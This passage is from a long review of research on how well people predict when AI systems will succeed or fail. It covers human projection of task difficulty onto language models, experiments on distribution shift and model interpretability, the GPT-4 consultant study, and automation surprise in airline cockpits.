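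The low scores seem more important than the models' order. Someone who assumed that a model would get everything wrong would score above 0.9 at the 99% threshold, as long as the model was less than 90% accurate. No model scored above 0.392. After seeing one answer, people could not predict any of these models' failures nearly well enough for high-stakes use. One answer may not be enough for that. Vafa and colleagues did not test what people conclude from several answers, and they note that the human generalization function may change as people get used to language models.

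### Why failing an easy task counts for so much

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that these patterns arise because people judge an AI system the way a teacher judges a student. In what they call the ability model, each student has some level of ability in a subject, and each problem has some level of difficulty. More ability raises the chance of success on every problem, and more difficulty lowers it for every student. Standardized tests use the same kind of model to turn answers into scores, and such models work well for people.

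An invented example shows what follows from it. A strong student solves 99% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, and a weak student solves 80% and 30%. A teacher who doesn't know which of the two she is dealing with starts at even odds, sees one result, and updates by Bayes' rule:

| What the teacher sees | Chance that the student is weak | Expected success on the next hard problem |
|---|---|---|
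| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 95% | 32% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 70% | 42% |
| Success on an easy problem | 45% | 52% |
| Success on a hard problem | 30% | 58% |

Failing an easy problem is strong evidence that a student is weak, because strong students almost never do it. The teacher learns almost nothing when a student solves one, since almost everyone can. Her reasoning is correct, and she would also be right to apply what she has learned to problems she has not yet set.

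People go wrong, according to Dreyfuss and Raux, when they carry human difficulty over to AI. They call this human projection, and represent it as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (actual difficulty for the AI)

A person with a λ of 0 sees correctly what is hard for the AI, while a person with a λ of 1 assumes that whatever is hard for people is equally hard for the AI. The ability model also explains why most of the answers in Vafa and colleagues' pilot changed nothing. People think mathematics and physics draw on similar abilities but mathematics and literature do not, so they infer nothing about literature from an answer about mathematics, or the reverse.

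The ability model fits language models poorly. A language model trained on a wide range of text can solve a problem that stumps most adults and then fail one that a ten-year-old would get right. Someone who thinks like a teacher will conclude from that failure that the model must be bad at the hard problems too.

### When human difficulty is a poor guide

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans would mislead people about how well an AI would do. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools, ranging from fourth grade to high school, and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. They gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and it failed about as often on problems that people found easy as on hard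 ones. Its success rate fell by only about 0.1 percentage points for each additional percentage point of people who failed a problem, with a standard error of about the same size.

Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that more people failed. In the main experiment, 911 people solved ten of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. For each additional percentage point of people who failed a problem, their estimates fell by 0.32 points for ChatGPT and 0.65 points for the other person.

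Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems, which was too high, and a 65% chance of solving the hardest, which was too low. Their average estimate across all the problems was 80%, almost exactly right, so a check of overall calibration would have missed both errors.

The slope for ChatGPT is about half as steep at least partly because participants had a higher opinion of ChatGPT, not because they believed it finds different things difficult. They thought it was better at mathematics than most people, and a better student's success rate falls more slowly as problems get harder. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the participants who were most optimistic about the other person, the slope was −0.35, nearly the same as for ChatGPT. The difference in slopes therefore doesn't show that people project only half of human difficulty onto AI.

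In the second part of the experiment, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw how it had done on a different one, and estimated again. As the ability model predicts, successes on problems they thought were hard raised their estimates more than successes on easy ones, and failures on easy problems lowered them more than failures on hard ones. Difficulty mattered much less after a failure. Going by the fitted slopes, the difference between an easy and a hard problem changed the revision by about 13 points after a success, but only about 5 after a failure.

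Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection a mistake in itself. A user who knows almost nothing about how an AI system works has to start somewhere, and human performance is familiar. Someone who ignored difficulty and learned about each type of task separately would avoid the bias, but might take much longer to learn anything useful.

### Whether feedback corrects it

Dreyfuss and Raux ran another experiment to test whether people drop the assumption once they have seen enough results. It used two sets of problems, marked blue and green. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI. Participants made 30 delegation decisions for each color, and after each one they learned whether the person or AI they had picked had solved the problem. At the end, they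 decided who should handle ten more problems of each color.

According to the theory, someone who projects fully can't settle on the best policy, however many results she sees, and ends up using the AI for everything or for nothing. If she uses it only for the green problems, she sees it beat people there and concludes that it has more ability than they do. She then expects it to be better at the blue problems too, so she hands those over. If she uses it only for the blue problems, she sees it do worse than people and stops using it altogether.

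To vary how much people projected, the researchers presented the AI in two ways. Some participants saw "Morgan", which had a humanlike logo and typed its answers letter by letter. Others saw a "black box" described without reference to a person. In the final decision, 34% of the Morgan group gave the AI both sets of problems, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The best policy was chosen by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group.

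Presenting the AI as a person seems to have made people more likely to use it where it was worse. The groups were small, with 59 and 58 people, and came from a second sample. In the first sample, of 309 people, the black box also reduced the share who handed everything over, but it didn't increase the share who chose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux thought many participants had misjudged which color was harder for people, so they repeated the experiment with the blue problems labeled as grade-school level and the green ones as high-school level. The drop in the share who handed everything over appeared in both samples, so it is better supported than the increase in the share who chose the best policy.

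The results on feedback are also fairly encouraging. Even in the Morgan group, more than half of the participants reached the policy that, in theory, someone who projects fully would never reach. Those who handed everything to the AI didn't lose much, since it would solve an average of 6.6 out of ten blue problems and people would solve 7.8. But participants had only two clearly marked categories to learn and got immediate feedback on every choice, advantages that a developer moving from bug fixes to security reviews doesn't have.

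### Judging a system by how strange its mistakes are

People project similarity as well as difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to one in a library and returns an answer that people have already checked. When it fails, it gives good advice that doesn't answer the question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is as useless as advice on the best brand of baby food. But a person who misheard the question might give the first answer, while it is much harder to imagine a person giving the second.

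The researchers searched real conversations for pairs of equally useless answers to the same user question, where one answer was a more understandable mistake than the other. They then showed 905 parents and expecting parents three helpful answers followed by two useless ones. Half of the participants saw the more understandable useless answers, and the other half saw the stranger ones.

After the strange mistakes, participants' estimates of how often Dewey gave useful answers fell 80% further than after the understandable ones. When they could choose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a list of articles, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% in the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% went on to use it, compared with 3.3%. (That is only about 6 people against 15.)

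Both groups were estimating the same chatbot's success rate, so if their estimates differed, at least one was wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that those who saw the strange mistakes overreacted, because Dewey measures similarity between texts in its own way and is usually helpful. They seem right about its success rate, but a parent might reasonably also care how a system fails, and avoid one whose failures she can't anticipate.

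### How good a guide human difficulty is

Projection leads to wrong predictions only where human difficulty is a poor guide to AI difficulty, and the mathematics problems were an extreme case. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that human difficulty predicted the success of language models rather well. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. They rated each item's difficulty by how likely people thought an average person was to fail it. Every model's accuracy fell as the ratings rose, and the correlations were high except for the BLOOM models on addition.

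They found no level of difficulty low enough that users could trust the models not to make errors. Models that could add numbers with dozens of digits sometimes failed on sums like 3,913 plus 92. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest items. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items and much less on easy ones, though it was almost perfect on science questions of up to medium difficulty.

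This is compatible with the flat line that Dreyfuss and Raux found for ChatGPT, partly because a relationship that is obvious over a wide range of difficulty can disappear over a narrow one. Zhou and colleagues used sums of up to 100 digits and anagrams of up to 20 letters, while Dreyfuss and Raux used only school mathematics.

The kind of difficulty probably matters too. Within a single task like addition, a sum with more carrying gives both people and models more chances to make a mistake. School problems vary in many other ways. People may fail one because they have forgotten a formula since leaving school, which is hardly a problem for a language model. The estimate for ChatGPT was also too imprecise to rule out a weak relationship. The two studies agree about easy problems, since ChatGPT failed about a fifth of those that nearly everyone could solve.

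All of these models are old, and no one seems to have published a rerun of either Vafa and colleagues' survey or Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments with current ones. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on whether the same questions are difficult for models and people. It compared 13 models with medical students on 7,485 exam questions that are not publicly available. For questions without images, the correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models was 0.32 on the first of the two exams that students take and 0.33 on the second.

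The researchers then listed the questions that at most 30% of students got right and, separately, those that at least two of the leading models got wrong. On the first exam, 128 questions were hard for students and 93 were hard for models, but only 12 were on both lists. On the second, 197 were hard for students and 323 for models, with 40 on both lists. The strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 96% and 99% of the questions that most students failed. Students correctly answered more than half of the questions on the models' list.

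On the first exam, 9% of the questions that were hard for students were also hard for models, compared with 3% of all questions. On the second exam, the figures were 20% and 10%. Knowing that students struggle with a question is therefore evidence that models will too, but a person who relied on this projection would spend most of her checking on questions the models get right and miss most of the ones they get wrong.

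Questions with images were a clearer trap. On the first exam, students were 1.2 times as likely to get a question wrong if it came with an image. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 7 times as likely, and Claude Opus 4.6 more than 23 times, with its accuracy falling from 99% to 83%. Someone going by what students find difficult would hardly have thought to treat these questions differently. (One score for overall ability can't represent a pattern like this, which is a reason to build profiles of many separate abilities.)

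### When people and models make the same mistakes

In some areas projection works much better. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible endings. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder, but people and models often choose "warmer". Both reason better about someone north of Chicago than about someone north of a painting, although the logic is the same. People got 71% right overall. Across types of scenario, the accuracy of Gemma-4-12b, the model that resembled people most, had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy.

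People who share these models' mistakes can predict their outputs more easily but have more trouble predicting when the models will be wrong. A person who thinks that the soup gets warmer will predict the model's output correctly but also believe that it is the right answer. People's mistakes were not just slips, since participants in a second group of 70 tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same scenario again, and some defended them.

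The most capable models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 (90% correct) and GPT-5.2 (87% correct), also made errors that resembled people's less closely. If that pattern continues, human mistakes will become a less useful guide to AI mistakes as models improve, at least for this kind of reasoning.

Researchers who study language models may take the same shortcut. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on using models in place of human participants, warns that researchers who see a model answer like a person on one task may expect its performance to carry over to related tasks as a person's would.

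### Predicting choices that have no right answer

All of this concerns whether a model will be right, but agents also make choices for people where the best option depends on the person, such as how much risk to take with their money. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) tested whether people can predict those choices. Three hundred people in the United States made nine economic decisions for themselves, then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot acting for a human user. They saw the exact instructions the chatbot had received and earned a bonus for each accurate prediction, but didn't know the chatbot was GPT-4o. The results supported the main hypotheses, which the researchers had registered beforehand in *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025).

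| Decision | People's own average | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens demanded for waiting 60 days instead of getting 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

On eight of the nine decisions, the average prediction was only 8% to 20% of the way from what people chose to what GPT-4o chose. On the other, the bet in the table, people expected GPT-4o to take more risk than they did, but it took much less.

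Individuals also projected their own preferences. In the decisions about giving, someone who gave 10 tokens more than average expected GPT-4o to give about 4 more. Participants also predicted a tenth decision, which He and colleagues had not asked them to make themselves. Those who had been generous in the earlier decisions expected GPT-4o to be generous in this one too, so they can't just have been repeating their earlier answers.

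Participants who used AI more often were no better at predicting GPT-4o and showed no sign of projecting substantially less. Participants received no feedback during the experiment, and everyday use offers little feedback on choices like these. GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers made it answer without reasoning first, so the gaps in the table may not hold for newer systems. He and colleagues expect the individual projection to last longer. If people with different tastes each expect the same chatbot to share theirs, most of them will be wrong whatever it does.

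When another 300 people predicted other participants' choices, they projected their own preferences about as strongly as people had onto GPT-4o, but their average predictions were much closer to the truth. They expected others to give away 24 tokens out of 100, and the actual average was 20. Projecting led to smaller errors here because other people's choices were, on average, close to what a person would guess from her own.

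He and colleagues also work out how projection affects delegation, and their result is much like the one about arithmetic and calculus. Suppose a user doesn't have time to look into a decision, and her default is typically 10 tokens away from her best choice. An AI system's choice would be 70 tokens away, but she notices only 15% of that gap, so it seems 10.5 tokens off to her and she keeps her default. Then an update reduces the gap to 60 tokens, which seems like 9 to her, so she starts delegating. Her decisions go from about 10 tokens off to 60.

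## Experiments that compare familiar with unfamiliar cases

When the developer asks her agent for its first security review, she has watched it do other work but never this kind. An experimenter could measure how much worse people predict in that situation by letting them watch a system do one kind of task, then asking them to predict its behavior on that kind and on another before they see any output. Almost no one has done this. Most experiments that compare familiar and unfamiliar cases measure something close to prediction rather than prediction itself, so it matters what each one measured.

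Some experiments measure agreement, which is how often the person and the AI give the same answer. Two doctors who separately diagnose the same patient with flu agree, even though neither tried to predict the other's diagnosis. Other experiments measure reliance, which is how much the AI's output changes the person's decision, or how well the work turns out. Any of these measures can change between familiar and unfamiliar cases without a change in how well people predict the AI.

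In these experiments, "unfamiliar" usually means unlike the system's training data or beyond what the system can do. The participants had known the system for only minutes, so even the familiar cases were hardly routine for them the way bug fixes are for the developer.

### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

Researchers usually test how well people work with an AI system on cases drawn at random from the same data that trained it. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) argued that the AI performs best on such cases, and designed an experiment in which half of the cases came from outside the training range.

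They trained a simple linear classifier on part of each of three datasets. Two of the datasets described criminal defendants. The task in the first was to predict whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear in court, and the task in the second was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. They trained the classifiers only on defendants aged at least 25 in the first dataset and 26 in the second, so younger defendants were out-of-distribution. The third dataset contained online biographies, and the task was to predict which of five professions, such as surgeon or teacher, each person had. They trained this classifier only on biographies of at least 281 characters, so shorter ones were out-of-distribution.

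For each task, Liu and colleagues divided 1,296 crowd workers into six groups of 216. Participants judged ten cases from inside the training range and ten from outside it. One group saw nothing from the AI. Two groups saw the AI's predictions and some explanation of them on five or six practice cases, but had no help in the test. The other three also saw the AI's predictions in the test.

The group that worked without the AI shows how hard the cases were:

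| Task | People, inside the training range | People, outside it | AI, inside | AI, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violations | 60.9% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 54.5% | 65.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 68.4% | 84.1% | 76.6% |

Guessing would score 50% on either of the defendant tasks, so on younger defendants neither the people nor the AI did much better than a coin. (The researchers chose the age and length limits that made the AI's accuracy drop the most, so an ordinary shift might well do less damage.)

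People agreed with the AI about 10 percentage points less often on younger defendants than on older ones. With biographies, people generally agreed with the AI slightly more often on the short ones, where it was less accurate, but the difference was less than 4 points and usually less than 2.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people recognized that the AI was more likely to be wrong about younger defendants. If that were right, ordinary people who know nothing about a system's training data could tell when a case differs from that data, and adjust for it.

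### Whether people sensed the shift

The results from the group that never saw the AI make this hard to believe. These participants judged the defendants, and the researchers compared their judgments with the AI's afterwards. Their answers also matched the AI's less often on younger defendants, in both datasets, and distrust can't be the reason because they knew nothing about the AI.

Part of the drop is simple arithmetic. Suppose a person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. On a yes-or-no question they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

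agreement = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)

With the accuracies in the table, that gives agreement of 54% for older defendants and 51% for younger ones in the pretrial task, and 53% and 51% in the reoffending task. Agreement is 2 or 3 points lower for younger defendants only because both sides are closer to guessing.

The rest of the drop probably comes from mistakes that people and the AI shared. On older defendants, people tended to agree with the AI at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right, as one would expect if both relied on the same cues. In the pretrial task, the features that participants most often named as important were largely those most closely related to the outcome, such as earlier failures to appear in court. Younger defendants have had less time to build up a record, so these cues may have led people and the AI to the same prediction less often. This last step is a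 guess, but it doesn't require people to have sensed anything about the AI.

The groups that saw the AI's predictions in the test don't seem to have become wary of it on younger defendants. In the pretrial task, they agreed with its wrong predictions about younger defendants more often than the group that never saw the AI, which suggests that those predictions still influenced them. In the reoffending task, agreement didn't fall significantly between older and younger defendants in two of the three groups that saw the predictions, although it did fall in the group that had never seen the AI. None of the kinds of help measurably changed people's accuracy in either task.

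Liu and colleagues also listened to 15 university students think aloud in a pilot study. The students tended to reject a prediction when the AI's explanation clashed with their own views about crime. One thought drug offenses too minor to suggest that a defendant would break the terms of release. Another couldn't see why the AI treated a violent offense as a sign that the defendant would comply. A student with such views will disagree with the AI more often in some sets of cases than in others. If the AI is also less accurate in those sets, the disagreement will look like caution, even though it comes from the student's opinions about defendants.

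The biography results fit the same explanation. People who couldn't see the AI's predictions still matched its correct answers more often on short biographies than on longer ones. They were about 5 points more accurate on the short texts, for whatever reason, and a more accurate person will match more of an AI's correct answers. Liu and colleagues propose that people were confident about longer texts and overruled the AI, but relied on it when a text was too short to judge. That may have happened in the groups that saw its predictions, but it can't explain the result in the group that didn't.

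The rival explanation, that people just judged the two sets of cases differently, accounts for most of the result, but it doesn't rule out some real wariness as well. Raw agreement rates don't measure reliance. Measuring it would require finding how much seeing a prediction raises agreement on familiar cases, and checking whether it raises agreement less on unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues point out that the younger defendants were harder for people to judge, and ask for further work on how this affects decisions.

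Participants in this experiment never had to predict the AI's answers, and the experiment did not depend on their knowing that the cases had changed. At about the same time, *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) examined how people rely on a model when they know about a covariate shift, a distribution shift in which the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same.

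### An apartment with three bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict a model's output on both ordinary and strange inputs. The model estimated the selling prices of apartments in New York City. Participants first practiced on ten apartments and learned their actual prices. For each apartment after that, they guessed the model's estimate, saw it, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

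The test had twelve apartments. Ten were ordinary. The last two had far too many bathrooms for their size, and the model priced them much too high. Some participants saw the formula inside the model and others saw only which features it used. The formula had either two features or eight. In the two-feature version, the published estimates work out to

price = $1,000 × square feet + $350,000 × bathrooms − $260,000

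The twelfth apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model's formula gives it a price of $1,516,000, compared with $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom. Anyone who has lived in a small apartment can see that two more bathrooms wouldn't add $700,000 to its value, as long as they notice how many bathrooms it has.

A formula helps people predict a model if they can work it out in their heads. On the ten ordinary apartments, participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's estimates. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, with average errors $129,000 larger. The average apartment sold for about $1.2 million.

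Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues didn't publish the figure that would matter most here, which is how well people guessed the model's estimates for the strange apartments. They do mention that people who couldn't see the formula guessed too low on those apartments, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. A sensible person would have allowed for it, so this looks like another case of people expecting a model to reason as a person would. It is also the closest any of these experiments comes to directly observing people mispredict a model's output on unfamiliar inputs.

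Being able to predict the model did not help people correct it. On the twelfth apartment, participants who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those who did not. Participants who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model best, and they priced the apartment at $1.48 million on average, close to the model's rounded estimate of $1.5 million. The researchers had expected that seeing the formula would help. They repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices scaled down to ordinary American levels, and got the same result.

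This case clearly shows the difference between output prediction and success prediction. Someone with the formula can work out that the model will output $1.5 million, but may not consider whether anybody would pay that.

The same experiment also shows what the model did for people's own estimates, compared with a group that had no model. On ordinary apartments the model made people more accurate. On the eleventh apartment, which had two bathrooms in 750 square feet, it made them less accurate. The two-feature model's estimate was $1,190,000 and the apartment had actually sold for $649,000. People who saw the model's estimate ended up closer to the truth than the model was, so they corrected some of the error, but they would have done better without it. (The twelfth apartment was invented and has no true price, so the researchers couldn't check accuracy there.)

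The researchers ran two follow-up experiments to find out why the formula did harm. In one, 1,000 participants priced all of the apartments on their own before seeing the model, and the harm disappeared. In the other, with 800 participants, the researchers dropped the step in which people guessed the model's estimate, and warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who weren't warned, those who saw the formula again stuck closer to the inflated price. Participants who were warned priced the unusual apartments lower, and seeing the formula no longer made a difference.

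Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that people who saw the formula had too much to look at and missed the unusual number of bathrooms. The warning result fits this explanation well. The researchers had also suspected that people were anchoring on their own guess of the model's estimate, but showing the formula did harm again in the last experiment, where nobody made such a guess, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. People seem to have been able to see that the price was wrong once they noticed that the apartment was strange. That is encouraging, but the researchers knew which apartments to warn about because they had picked them or made them up. A user in a new setting usually has nobody to give that warning.

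The four experiments included only three strange apartments, which always came near the end, after the model had made a series of fairly sensible estimates. The researchers chose this order because people trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake. However, the order makes it hard to separate the effect of an apartment's strangeness from the effect of its position. A person who saw the three-bathroom apartment first might have been more suspicious of the estimated price. Still, the order resembles how people tend to meet unfamiliar cases in practice, after a long run of ordinary ones.

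### Consultants inside and outside GPT-4's competence

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) studied 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group on tasks much closer to real work than pricing an apartment, which takes seconds. The study first appeared as a working paper in September 2023, less than a year after chatbots like ChatGPT became widely available, and the journal *Organization Science* published it in March 2026.

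The title refers to the uneven line between what an AI system can and can't do. Tasks that seem equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides of the line, even when they belong to the same piece of work. The line is an error boundary that separates whole tasks instead of single inputs.

The researchers gave consultants two kinds of assignment. The first was to develop a new product and plan how to bring it to market, which was within GPT-4's abilities. The second, which was beyond them, was a brand strategy case in which the figures in a spreadsheet suggested one conclusion, but consultants needed details from interview notes to reach the right one. The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts.

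Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarizes the results. On the product assignment, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. On the brand case, 84.5% of consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the overview. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews.

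A rough calculation suggests that GPT-4 misled only a minority of the consultants who had it. Suppose it always pointed to the wrong answer, and that consultants who didn't follow it did as well as those working alone. Then about 16% of those with only GPT-4 must have followed it (0.836 × 84.5% is about 70.6%), and about 29% of those who also had the overview. A loss of 14 or 25 points is still very large for experienced people doing work much like their own, and it is odd that the group with some instruction in using the tool did worse than the group with none. The overview may have made people more inclined to use GPT-4, or more confident in its output, without teaching them where it fails.

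This experiment is only indirect evidence that users can't tell where an AI system's competence ends, though people often cite it as proof, because the accuracy figures don't come from predictions. Consultants could read GPT-4's analysis before they answered, so one who expected it to struggle with the interviews might still have been convinced by a fluent, well-organized answer. That would be a failure to detect an error rather than to predict one, and Harvard Business School does blame overreliance on the output.

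The pattern would also look the same if the consultants had no view about where the boundary was. Someone who trusted GPT-4 with everything would do better on the product assignment and worse on the brand case, as the consultants did on average. But she would have no skill at predicting the system on either task, like the user in the invented example near the start who always predicts success. The results show that trusting GPT-4 did more harm on work outside its competence, which would be true however well or badly people predicted its performance.

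Both assignments resembled the consultants' everyday work, and probably few people at the time had much practice using GPT-4 for either, so the comparison was not between a familiar task and an unfamiliar one. One assignment was also graded for quality and the other for correct answers, so the difference between the two sets of results doesn't measure the size of a drop in performance.

The experiment does show that professional experience with a task doesn't protect people from following an AI system that gets the task wrong. Experienced consultants have a good sense of which cases are hard for consultants, but the German medical exam results showed that this is a weak guide to which cases are hard for a model.

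### What has changed since

The systems in these experiments are all old. Liu and colleagues and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used linear models that fit on a page, and GPT-4 is several generations behind. A current model might well catch the detail in the interview notes, so the brand case is weak evidence of where the boundary is today. The distribution shifts are also dated, because Liu and colleagues knew that their model's training range stopped at age 25, and nobody knows a large language model's training range that precisely.

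Better systems might make it harder for users to learn from experience the boundary between what a system can and can't do, because they fail less often. A user who watches a system attempt 30 tasks sees 12 failures on average if it succeeds 60% of the time, but only one or two if it succeeds 95% of the time. Twelve failures might reveal a pattern, but one or two hardly can. If the better system then meets a new kind of task on which it succeeds only 60% of the time, the user will have a lot of confidence in it and almost no information about how it fails. This argument rests on arithmetic, not an experimental result, and better systems may also fail less on new tasks, in which case the user's ignorance would do less harm.

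No published experiment seems to have had the same people predict how a current language model or agent would behave on both routine and novel tasks. Kim and colleagues had users predict how current coding agents would rank, but only on the users' own sessions, so there was no unfamiliar work to compare. Han and colleagues followed people as they learned where a speech translator went wrong, but used the same two topics throughout.

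An experiment comparing familiar with unfamiliar tasks wouldn't be especially hard to run. Experimenters could recruit developers who have used an agent on bug fixes for a few months and show them new requests, half for bug fixes and half for something they have never given it. The developers would estimate the chance of success before the agent starts. For each kind of task, the experimenters would then report how much better the estimates were than always guessing the base rate, as well as their accuracy.

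For now, these are the comparisons available:

| Study | Familiar and unfamiliar cases | What it measured | Difference on unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, defendants | Older defendants, like the training data; younger ones, unlike it | Agreement | About 10 points lower, including among people who never saw the AI |
| Liu and colleagues, biographies | Longer biographies, like the training data; shorter ones, unlike it | Agreement | Less than 4 points, generally higher |
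| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, guesses about the model | Ordinary apartments; apartments with too many bathrooms | Output prediction | Guesses too low among people who couldn't see the formula; no size published |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people's own prices | The same apartments | Task results | The model made people more accurate on ordinary apartments and less accurate on a strange one |
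| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | An assignment GPT-4 could do; one it could not | Task results | GPT-4 raised quality by about 32% on the first and cut correct answers by 14 to 25 points on the second |

No experiment in the table reports how much worse people predict an AI system when the task is new to them. Only the experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measures prediction. It used two unusual apartments and a linear formula, and it reports the direction of the difference but not the size. Their data are public, so somebody could calculate the size.

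## Automation surprise in cockpits and cars

Participants in those experiments had known their system for minutes. Airline pilots use the same automation on every flight, after training that ends with a four-hour simulator test. Aviation researchers have studied how well pilots predict it since the 1980s and have collected many cases of automation surprise, even among experienced crews. These cases suggest that long experience of routine use does not reliably teach people to predict a system in unusual situations.

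### Why cockpit automation surprises experienced pilots

Much of this research concerns the flight management system, which can fly an airliner along a programmed route from shortly after takeoff until landing. Pilots can type in a whole route with speeds and altitudes, or use a simpler panel to dial in a single target, such as a new heading. The system has many modes, and the active mode determines which targets it follows and how it responds to a pilot's input. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, count at least five ways to change altitude.

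With so many modes, pilots can lose track of which one is active, a problem researchers call mode confusion. A familiar action can then have an unfamiliar result. Before a fatal crash at Bangalore in 1990, a pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude set earlier. In that phase of flight, this also switched the aircraft to a mode called open descent, which set the engines to idle. The system then maintained the target speed by descending much too fast. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but with the engines at idle it was too late to recover.

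A mode can also change without the pilot commanding it. If a pilot requests too steep a climb, the system abandons the requested rate to protect the airspeed and switches to a different mode. This is a sensible safety feature, but pilots have to foresee these changes as well as the effects of their own commands.

Pilots get weak feedback about what the automation is doing. The information is spread over several displays, and a new mode appears only as a short label on one of them. In a simulator, Sarter and Woods cut off the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign of the failure on the main display was that some symbols disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at that display.

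Routine flying does little to correct a faulty mental model of the automation, because pilots can avoid the parts they don't understand. They use a few methods they know well and switch to the simpler panel when things get complicated. Gaps in their understanding stay hidden until something happens that these methods don't cover.

Pilots knew they didn't fully understand the automation. In a survey by the researcher Earl Wiener, about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them. About 20% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. Sarter and Woods got similar answers from Boeing 737-300 pilots, and also asked them to describe the surprises. In 25 reports, pilots could not anticipate or understand what the system did to follow the descent path it had calculated. Another 28 described mode changes that nobody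 had commanded.

Another 54 occurred when the system rejected data that pilots had entered. The airline was flying three slightly different versions of the software at once, so a format that worked on one aircraft could fail on another. Like the players in the assembly-line game after Marvin's update, these pilots had correctly learned a version of the system that differed from the one they were using.

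Only 135 of the 887 pilots who received the survey replied, and those with a surprise to report may have been more likely to reply. The counts are therefore better evidence of what kinds of surprise occur than of how common they are.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods then built the reported problems into a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty airline pilots each flew it with an instructor in the other seat. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and the other six were about to finish training on the 737-300. During quiet stretches, the researchers asked what the system would do next, or how the pilot would respond if something went wrong.

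| Task or question | Pilots who managed it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern | 15 or more |
| Say how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 |
| Predict the two main autothrottle labels during takeoff | 5 |
| Say at what altitude the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode during the final descent | 3 |
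| Explain how the system controls speed in two types of automatic descent | 9 for one type, 8 for the other |

The aborted takeoff illustrates what the pilots were missing. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle automatically keeps moving the thrust levers toward takeoff thrust, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection step. When the researchers asked directly whether they would disconnect the autothrottle, three of the 16 realized their mistake, so those three had the knowledge but had not applied it. One of the four pilots who gave the right answer thought disconnecting was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen otherwise.

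A crew needs to leave the approach mode if a controller suddenly tells them to turn away from another aircraft. Seven pilots could not name any method that would work, and another seven named some that would work and some that would not. In a real emergency, they might have had to try several methods before one worked.

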